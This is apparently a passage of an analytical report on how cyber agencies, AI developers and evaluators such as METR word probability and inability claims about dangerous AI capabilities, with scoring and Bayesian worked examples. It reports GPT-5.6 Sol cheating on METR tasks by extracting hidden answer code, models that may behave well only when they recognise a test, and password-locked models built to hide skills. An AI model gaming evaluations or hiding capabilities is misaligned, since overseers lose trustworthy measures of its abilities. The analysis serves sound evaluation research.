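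The successful attempts were fully automated in that the model carried out the attack by itself. They were not end-to-end, because the attacker started with access to the network. The networks were also small and undefended. A 32-step attack requires sustained planning, which might count as advanced, but AISI stated that its evidence does not show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

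| Evidence | Fully automated? | End-to-end? | Advanced? | Who ran the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report, 2025 | No, people approved key steps | Nearly, once people had chosen targets | Arguable: a state-backed group with mostly common tools | Real attackers |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | Yes, once started | No, the attacker began inside the network | Arguable: many steps but no defences | Evaluators |

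Neither case meets the whole description. Combining the automation in the tests with the real victims of the espionage campaign would also be a mistake, because the tests are evidence of what a model can do and the campaign shows what one group did with a different, earlier model. Even if a model could run an attack alone, attackers may have no reason to remove people from an operation that already works.

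Both cases should still have raised the estimate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. Anyone who chose "unlikely" based on the pace of progress visible in May 2025 would have had good reason to revise that judgment a year later.

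The security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). That pace suggests a lot of automation, but it is unclear from the word "support" whether any single attack ran without people.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covers an NCSC blog post from 24 November. The NCSC had observed the rise since September and linked it to attackers' adoption of "agentic offensive frameworks", agent programs built for security testing. It said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. If "advanced" requires new techniques, these attacks would not count as advanced, however few people were involved.

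### What the NCSC said about 2028

The NCSC published its annual review, *State of the Cyber Nation*, on 3 November 2026. The following judgements bear on AI:

- It is "highly likely" (about 80 to 90%) that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* lists power stations, airports and hospitals among the targets.
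- More routine use of AI by Russian and Chinese hackers is also "highly likely" by 2028, as reported in Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*.
- AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This is how the NCSC summarised the review's chapter on AI, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

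None of these judgements updates the 2025 one on full automation. The NCSC could consistently hold that AI-powered ransomware is highly likely and that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely, because a criminal could use AI to write malware and carry out every other step by hand. The NCSC's summary of the AI chapter does not mention the 2025 judgement, and neither does techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* (2026), the technology trade association's account of the review. Readers of these headline judgements therefore cannot tell whether, or why, the NCSC has changed its mind about automation.

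Alongside the review, the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a separate assessment of trends to 2028. In December it followed this with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. "A major step change" is a strong statement about capability, but it is not a term on the yardstick, so nobody can convert it into a revised probability for the 2025 judgement.

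#### How the terms changed on the way to readers

Some retellings changed or omitted "highly likely". techUK wrote that AI-powered malware "will likely be used", which on the yardstick lowers the probability from about 80–90% to about 55–75%. The headline of the NCSC's own news release, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*, had no probability term. At the launch, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne spoke of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, a phrase that the yardstick does not define.

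The News' *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* also changed the deadline from "by 2028" to "before 2028", which would end the period in December 2027. "Within two years", counted from the news release, would extend it to November 2028.

Two reports had also differed on probability in June 2026, after Horne gave a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale by 2028. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reported that hackers "will use" AI to do this.

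In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC wrote that "there is a risk" that developers will put fast releases ahead of security. In its own press release about the assessment, it wrote that developers "will almost certainly" put speed ahead of sufficient security. "There is a risk" could describe a 5% chance, while "almost certainly" means at least 95%. An institute that adopts a probability scale should also apply it to press releases and headlines, because many readers will see nothing else.

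### Scoring "unlikely"

Suppose that the deadline has passed and everyone agrees on what happened. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to grade a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 30%, the middle of "unlikely", the score is

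- (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event occurs, and
- (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not.

The table shows the scores for nearby terms and for a flat statement that the event will not happen. The score for each term uses a figure near the middle of its range.

| Forecast | Score if the event occurs | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It will not happen (0%) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Remote chance (3%) | 0.94 | 0.001 |
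| Highly unlikely (15%) | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility (45%) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If someone develops fully automated advanced attacks in time, "unlikely" scores 0.49, while "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", treated as a forecast of 0%, scores 1.00, the worst possible score. If nobody develops them in time, the statement without a probability term scores better. An assessor who looked only at that outcome might decide to stop using probability terms.

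One outcome cannot show that an assessor is badly calibrated. At 30%, a fully automated attack in 2026 would be no more surprising than rain on a day with a 30% chance of it. Nor would the absence of such an attack prove that 30% was right, because 10% and 45% would also have allowed for it. A perfectly calibrated assessor who says 30% every time should expect an average score of

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

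A test of calibration needs many forecasts. Out of 20 independent events rated at 30%, about 6 should occur, but anything from 2 to 10 would be within the usual range of chance. The NCSC's texts contain dozens of probability terms, but only a few are "unlikely", and many of the others depend on the pace of AI progress. If progress is much faster than expected, a group of these judgements could fail together because of a single mistake.

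#### Nobody can score an undefined event

All of this assumes agreement on whether the event occurred. The score for "unlikely" differs by 0.40 depending on whether it did, whereas changing the forecast from 25% to 35% would alter the score by at most 0.14. In this case, defining "advanced" would help the later check more than giving a more exact probability.

"Fully automated" needs a defined starting point, because somebody always has to switch the system on. If choosing a target counts as human involvement, hardly any attack could qualify. "End-to-end" needs a defined start and finish. The attack could run from the first break-in to the theft of data, or it could extend to collecting a ransom. "Development" might refer to a working system in a laboratory, although the sentence about skilled actors suggests that the NCSC had real attackers in mind. An AI agent could also break into a real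 company during a test that goes wrong, and that intrusion could be fully automated even though nobody meant to attack the company.

Even with good definitions, someone has to find out what happened. Anthropic could count the human decisions in the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers leave no record with a developer. A victim's logs may show what the attacker did, but usually not whether a person approved it. Martin reports that the NCSC gave cheap, capable open models as one reason for the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

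A version of the 2025 judgement that someone could score might look like this. The definitions are invented, and the NCSC might have preferred others:

> There is a 25 to 35% chance that, by 31 December 2027, an attacker will use an AI system to break into an organisation's network from outside and steal data or disrupt a service. The attack counts only if no human makes a decision after the attacker names the target and goal, and if the organisation had installed current security fixes and was monitoring its network. The NCSC will publish its finding by June 2028, even if that finding is "cannot tell".

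"Cannot tell" is included because the absence of a confirmed case would otherwise count as a success for the forecast, even if nobody had been able to look. The NCSC could add a separate judgement about capability, such as the chance that any model will complete such an attack on a defended practice network by the same date. Evaluators could check the outcome in their own logs. AISI is adding active defences to its practice networks, which would make them a suitable test.

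## How developers and evaluators word their findings

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Critical is the level above "High" in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold. It never used a term from a defined probability scale. The wording comes from three 2026 OpenAI publications, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*.

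| Date | OpenAI's words | Evidence it cited |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" | A few days of internal tests, plus expert assessments |
| 18 August | Astra "may meet" the threshold | "Preliminary evidence" |
| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold | More tests, including expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |

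A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

By September OpenAI had strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an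 ordinary user account.

These successes rule out any general claim that Astra cannot do such things. Whether they cover "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI also summarised the threshold as exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than its definition. A model that needed help with every third step would fit the summary but not the definition.

### What "cannot rule out" tells a reader

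Someone who "cannot rule out" a capability thinks the probability that the model has it is above their threshold for ruling it out. OpenAI gave neither the probability nor the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the probability could be 2%, 50% or 99%, so the phrase fits almost any term on the PHIA yardstick, from "remote chance" to "almost certain".

Readers will narrow the phrase's meaning in different ways. Anyone who learned it from the 2007 Iran estimate, where it marked an unlikely or remote event, would have thought Critical capability improbable. OpenAI probably did not mean that, since it cited "strong enough performance" as its reason. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the phrase as "a designation", although OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until September.

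### The case for wording tied to a decision

"Cannot rule out" makes more sense as the reason for a precaution. Suppose that stronger safeguards cost *c*, that releasing or using a capable model without them would cause an average loss of *L*, and that the safeguards would prevent this loss. They are then worth having if

*pL* > *c*, that is, if *p* > *c*/*L*.

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, the safeguards are worth having at any probability above 2%. OpenAI should then tighten its controls whether the probability is 5% or 50%, and it does not need to know which figure is closer. The phrase indicates that the probability is above the threshold, which is all the decision depends on.

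Developers can also settle on this kind of wording quickly. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before it published, and had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. If it had waited for a well-founded estimate, people might have kept using the model under weaker controls.

Developers often say only how they will treat a model. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its report on the three new GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI writes that it is "treating" them as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. This commits OpenAI to the safeguards for that level without asserting that the models have reached it. Anthropic defends its own similar practice by arguing that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed it.

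But for the remaining category, the same OpenAI card states flatly that none of the models "reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement". OpenAI uses this claim to explain why it does not need the extra safeguards, so a mistake would leave people unprotected, whereas wrongly "treating as High" only leads to unnecessary precautions. Readers therefore need a probability most for the flat negative, but the card states it without one.

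### The difference between 5% and 50%

Other people also use these findings to make decisions, and their thresholds differ from the developer's. A hospital, for example, might bring forward an expensive security upgrade only if there were more than a 20% chance that a model like Astra was Critical. It should wait if the chance is 5% and start now if it is 50%. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with both probabilities, so the hospital can't use that phrase to decide.

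Nobody can score the phrase afterwards either. Even if Astra had turned out to be far below the threshold, it would still have been true that OpenAI could not rule out the capability in early August. If the September finding is correct, a numerical forecast of 5% would have had a Brier score of 0.90, and a forecast of 50% would have had a score of 0.25.

The September finding is some evidence of what a sensible August estimate would have been. Someone who reasons consistently and starts at 5% can expect to reach 95% at most about 5% of the time (5/95). Starting from 50%, the limit is about 53% (50/95). A rapid move to "we now believe" therefore fits a high starting estimate better than a low one, but one case can't settle the matter, and OpenAI's staff may never have had a number in mind.

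Another problem is that *t* can change without anyone noticing. If a developer "cannot rule out" a capability in one model and says the next "does not reach" the threshold, the evidence may have improved, or the developer may have become more willing to accept risk. OpenAI could have avoided these problems and still acted overnight by writing, for example, "We put the chance that Astra is Critical at 20 to 60%, and we apply these controls above 5%." These numbers are invented, but a range this wide would not have required much more testing.

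### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds of weapon.

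In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and applies the protections anyway. Its wording for CB-2 is much firmer: "We have determined that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold."

Anthropic wrote "determined" without having run a decisive test. It ran only automated tests, with no trials involving human experts, because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than its strongest model, Mythos 5. On those tests Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still ranked Opus 5 lower because it tended to get lost in checking its own work and to misjudge which details mattered.

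The main example was a protein-design exercise. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to produce 30 designs that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one, after it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins, and nothing in the other.

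Three runs may well reveal a real weakness, but better elicitation might remove a weakness like checking too much, for example with agent software that limits the time spent on checks. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run these experiments at scale, and that even expert researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model.

The determination also depends on an earlier one about Mythos 5. If Opus 5 is the weaker model, it can cross the threshold only if Mythos 5 does. The chance that Opus 5 crosses is therefore at most the chance that Mythos 5 crosses plus the chance that Anthropic has ranked them wrongly. Anthropic gave neither figure, but if they were 8% and 10%, the limit would be 18%, which is "very unlikely" under ICD 203, a much weaker claim than "does not cross".

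Anthropic came closer to a confidence statement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model below CB-2 and adds, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again judged that the model lacked CB-2 capabilities, partly because it differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. The summary mentions no uncertainty, but if Anthropic was unsure about Mythos 5.1, it should have been about as unsure about Opus 5.5, since it based that judgement partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1.

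#### Tests that no longer rule anything out

A developer can keep making the same inability claim after the evidence for it has changed completely. Anthropic previously used a set of research tasks as "rule-out" evaluations. A model that failed them almost certainly lacked the skills needed to meaningfully speed up AI research. Anthropic found that Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, and it no longer counts the set as evidence that a model is below the danger level.

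Opus 5 still "does not cross" the threshold for automated AI research. The claim now depends on two other findings:

- Anthropic's staff used the model in their daily work, and it did not seem close to being able to replace them, particularly the senior ones.
- Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the tests were saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". That is a little unfair to the evidence from daily work, because experienced users try a model on far more kinds of problem than any fixed test includes and have good reason to get the most out of it. But outsiders can't check these users' impressions, and Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures of progress.

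Anthropic gives statistical uncertainty for its general capability index. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% range of 158.0 to 167.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's score of 161.3. The range shows how precise the score is, but not how sure Anthropic is of its "does not cross" conclusion. A separate confidence rating could have shown that the evidence for that conclusion had moved from scored tests to expert opinion.

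### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will cause serious harm by acting against their developers' and users' intentions. This rating depends partly on a claim about what the models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument with the claim that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

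| Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | "low rather than very low" |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | "low" |

Neither the summary of the Opus 5 card nor its chapter on catastrophic risks gives a range for "very low" or grades the evidence separately. The range must be fairly wide, because Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 "very low" before Mythos Preview appeared and still used "very low" after judging that the risk had risen. The summary for Opus 5.5 gives only the word "low" and refers readers to the August report, which has a section of definitions.

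Anthropic attributed the move from "very low" in July to "low" in late September to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The change does not mean that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5.

Can more uncertainty make a risk higher? It can if the estimate was near zero because people trusted a safety check. Say the chance of serious harm is 0.1% if Anthropic's checks on its models work and 2% if they do not. With a 5% chance that the checks don't work, the overall risk is

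0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.2%.

If the incidents raise that 5% to 30%, the overall risk rises to about 0.7%, more than three times as high, even though nobody has found a dangerous model. Anthropic may have reasoned this way, or it may have thought the risk was about the same and chosen "low" because it felt less sure. Anthropic could have shown which it meant by using a separate confidence term.

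The August report also raises the question of how several weaker judgements combine into a stronger one. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe harmful tendencies that show up in most situations and that nobody has detected. It supports this with four separate claims:

- Experience with earlier models makes such tendencies "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour makes them "somewhat unlikely".
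- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training used for these particular models produced them.
- The tests of the models' behaviour make them "unlikely".

Four lines of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds started even, and that each "unlikely" would on its own lower the probability to 30% and each "somewhat unlikely" to 40%. If the four lines are independent, their odds multiply to (3/7)² × (2/3)² ≈ 0.08, a probability of about 7.5%. The conclusion would be much weaker if the lines shared a fault, such as models that behave well whenever they recognise a test. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that this may be more common than it believes.

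### METR's measurement and its conclusion

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, dealt with weak evidence more openly. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

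| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do, and produces a figure far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

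METR still wrote "we do not believe" about two claims: that GPT-5.6 Sol would make it possible to automate AI research completely, and that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgements on other benchmark scores, provided by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together, the scores and the trend led it to think that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

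METR stated its measurement separately from its conclusion, so readers can tell what would weaken its case. A better estimate of the time horizon might change little if it fell near the low end. If OpenAI's benchmark scores proved misleading, METR would lose one of its two main reasons. Readers must also supply a step that the summary omits, which is that the best existing models could not fully automate AI research either.

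In its November 2025 report, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement", partly because the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. In June, METR explained why it could no longer use its main measurement this way.

METR's June conclusion does not include a likelihood. "We do not believe" is close to "we believe ... will not be", which the intelligence readers in Wark's survey most often put at 80%. A reader who interpreted METR's wording the same way would infer a 20% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, but METR may have meant 1%. METR also gave no overall confidence level, although its account of the evidence would have helped readers choose one.

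METR disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. It wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that were based on non-public information. It therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Neither ICD 203 nor the IPCC guidance has a term for evidence that the subject of a report has supplied and can withhold.

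When developers summarise outside tests, they can leave out how strongly the findings support a conclusion. Anthropic described METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as "consistent with" its own assessment that the model's AI research risk was low. That could mean that METR found strong support for the assessment, or only that it found nothing to contradict it.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Several bear directly on inability claims. Developers should report:

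- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards switched on, and how they elicited its abilities
- how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the scores are
- how the results support the overall conclusion, and what would prove that conclusion wrong
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and how much time there was to interpret them before release

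If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard is about the quality of reporting, so a poor test can meet every criterion if it is clearly described. They call the standard version 1 and intend to revise it.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the checklist. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently, and all three then settled any differences. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The three model reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the comparison shows the better end of common practice. They came out before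 the standard did, so gaps in them are not failures to comply with it.

There are 23 criteria if each set of alternatives is counted as one. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of them, and fully met eight of those for at least one test. The best results for a single test were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report met the other seven criteria, even partly. None included an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete result that would overturn its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

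One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide an improvement. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems, when the easier format may have been unable to show the difference.

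The Opus 5 card, published more than a year after these reports, includes some of the details that STREAM asks for. For its RNA design test, Anthropic reported eight attempts per model, the computing resources and time allowed, and a comparison group of 57 people. It also set "benchmarks of notable capability" in advance of the results it reported, but passing them would not by itself overturn the CB-2 judgement. Opus 5 passed one of the two benchmarks for the RNA test and the one for predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble, and Anthropic still determined that it was below the threshold. Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so a failure would have supported the claim that the model lacked the capability, but a pass did not show that the model had it.

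The STREAM checklist would require Anthropic to name a result that would settle the question, but not to state how probable its conclusion is. STREAM's criterion on uncertainty covers the test scores, so a developer could report full error bars and still write "does not cross" without indicating whether the chance of being wrong is 1% or 30%.

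## From a failed test to a probability term

Test scores alone don't show how likely a conclusion such as "does not cross" is to be wrong. An evaluator also needs to know how probable the capability seemed before the test and how often such a test misses a capability the model has. To illustrate how much each matters, suppose an institute gives a model 60 attempts at one practice network attack, and the model fails every time.

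### What 60 failures show

The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate under these conditions could be higher. If the model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all 60 with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

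When no patients have a side effect, medical researchers often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of patients. Here it gives 3/60, or 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the full formula has the advantage of also working for stricter standards. At 99% confidence, the upper bound is 7.4%.

The usual formula for error bars doesn't work here. It estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and 60 identical failures have none, so the error bars have zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this wrongly suggests certainty. The exact two-sided interval in *Scoring What Matters* (2026) would run from 0 to 6.0%. Its upper end is higher than 4.9% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

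An upper bound also depends on how much testing was done, so it should not be read as an estimate. After only 10 failures the bound would be 26%, but that would not be evidence that the model succeeds a quarter of the time. Drug regulators have a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three can suggest that a side effect nobody saw in the trials is more common than it really is.

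The 4.9% upper bound holds only under the test's conditions and is not the probability that the model has the capability. The model might always fail with the institute's agent software but succeed half the time with a better version. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no reported side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. The upper bound accounts for the number of attempts, but not for how well the test could detect the capability.

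### Adding the miss rate

Suppose that before the test the institute put the chance that the model was capable at 30%, meaning that some available method would make it succeed. This 30% is the prior. Let *m* be the miss rate, the probability that a capable model fails the whole test. Assume also that an incapable model always fails, which is reasonable if the evaluators check the transcripts for shortcuts.

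Out of 1,000 models like this one, 700 would be incapable and would all fail. Of the 300 capable models, 300*m* would fail as well. The chance that a model which failed is capable is therefore the capable failures divided by all the failures. This is Bayes' rule:

P(capable given failure) = 0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7).

| Miss rate | Chance that the model is capable | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | Almost no chance |
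| 50% | 17.6% | Very unlikely |
| 90% | 27.8% | Unlikely |

Every row has the same test result and the same upper bound of 4.9%, but the correct term differs in each. With a miss rate of 90%, the institute has learned almost nothing, because the 60 failures lowered its estimate only from 30% to 27.8%.

### Why more attempts do not settle it

A capable model can fail the whole test because it was unlucky, or because something in the set-up, such as unsuitable agent software or a low cap on computing power, prevents it from succeeding. More attempts reduce the role of luck but don't fix the set-up.

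Suppose the set-up has a 50% chance of blocking a capable model completely, and an unblocked capable model succeeds in 5% of attempts. The miss rate after *n* attempts is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Miss rate | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 80% | 25.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 52% | 18.3% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50% | 17.6% |

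Increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 60 is worthwhile, but increasing it from 60 to 600 barely changes the chance that the model is capable, even though it makes the upper bound look far more impressive. An evaluation report that gave only the upper bound would make the 600-attempt test seem like much stronger evidence of inability than it is.

### Confidence as uncertainty about the miss rate

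Suppose two institutes run the same test with the same prior. The first has used its method on many models and knows the method misses about half of the capable ones. The second has no such record and considers miss rates of 10, 50 and 90% equally plausible. Bayes' rule uses the average miss rate, which is 50% for both, so both put the chance that the model has the capability at 17.6% and write "very unlikely".

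The second institute should be less confident in its estimate than the first, because the first knows its miss rate and the second doesn't. Learning that rate could lower the second institute's estimate to 4.1% or raise it to 27.8%. Its evidence is therefore weaker, even if its logs are just as good and it made just as many attempts.

This suggests a way to choose the confidence level, which ICD 203 leaves open. The institute can calculate the probability using the lowest and highest miss rates it finds plausible. If both results fall under the same likelihood term, "high confidence" is reasonable as far as the miss rate is concerned. If the results span three terms, as they do for the second institute, confidence should be low.

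Writing "almost no chance" with low confidence would not help the second institute because, with a prior of 30%, that term requires an average miss rate of at most about 12%.

### What could reveal the miss rate

**Better elicitation.** Evaluators can retest a model with improved methods to see what the original test missed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one case. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. With new agent software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it had several. The original set-up had therefore missed 95% of what the model could do on this set. This is a single case that Barnett and Thiergart chose to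 illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often this happens, and typical miss rates may be much lower.

A retest is also informative if the model fails again. Suppose the first test has a miss rate of 50%, and a second one, with fine-tuning, would miss a fifth of the capable models that the first one missed. Together they miss 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of capable models, and the chance that the model is capable falls from 17.6% to 4.1%. This drop is far larger than the one the institute got from 540 extra attempts with the old set-up.

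All 60 attempts were at the same practice network, which might have an unusual feature that makes a capable model fail every time. Ten attempts at each of six networks would reduce this risk, but luck would matter more on each network, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. The tests would also still share some weaknesses, such as the agent software. Barnett and Thiergart add that success rates only carry over reliably to tasks from the same set, and attackers' real targets do not come from a test set.

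An institute can measure its miss rate directly if it knows which models are capable. It could train capable models to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a password, mix them with incapable ones, and give them to testers who don't know the password. If the testers missed 4 of 20 capable models, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with an exact 95% range of about 6 to 44%. With the 30% prior, the chance that the original model is capable would be about 8%, or from 2 to 16% across that range.

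If the testers missed none of the 20 models, the formula for zero successes would apply again, with misses counted in place of successes. The upper bound on the miss rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, which is still slightly too high for "almost no chance". The institute would need 23 hidden-capability models without a miss to get below 12.3%, the highest miss rate that allows the term. Using the upper bound as the miss rate is cautious, but it shows that the number of models matters, and the institute made all 60 of its attempts on one model.

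This method could make a test look better than it is, because a skill that someone has deliberately hidden may be easier to recover than one that depends on agent software nobody has written. Fine-tuning is the obvious way to uncover a hidden skill, but Barnett and Thiergart think it might work where people can supply examples, such as known security flaws, and not for kinds of attack that humans have never discovered. A miss rate measured on models with hidden skills would therefore apply mainly to skills that people already understand.

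### How much the prior matters

The 30% prior could come from the share of similar models that proved capable, from results on related tests or from a survey of specialists. The institute should set it before the test, or at least without using the result, because otherwise the 60 failures count twice. The next table shows the chance that a model with 60 failures is capable, for three priors.

| Prior | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 50% | Miss rate 90% |
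|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| 60% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 57.4% |

A developer with a prior of 5% and a critic with a prior of 60% could agree on every detail of the test, including a miss rate of 50%, and still end up with probabilities of 2.6% and 42.9% that the model is capable. In the bottom right cell, the correct ICD 203 term for the model being capable after 60 failures is "likely". The top left cell has no correct term, because the ICD 203 scale stops at 1%.

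The prior also becomes outdated. If models are improving quickly, the share of last year's models that had the capability is too low a prior for this year's models, even if the test is unchanged.

### An attempt to put probabilities on a whole argument

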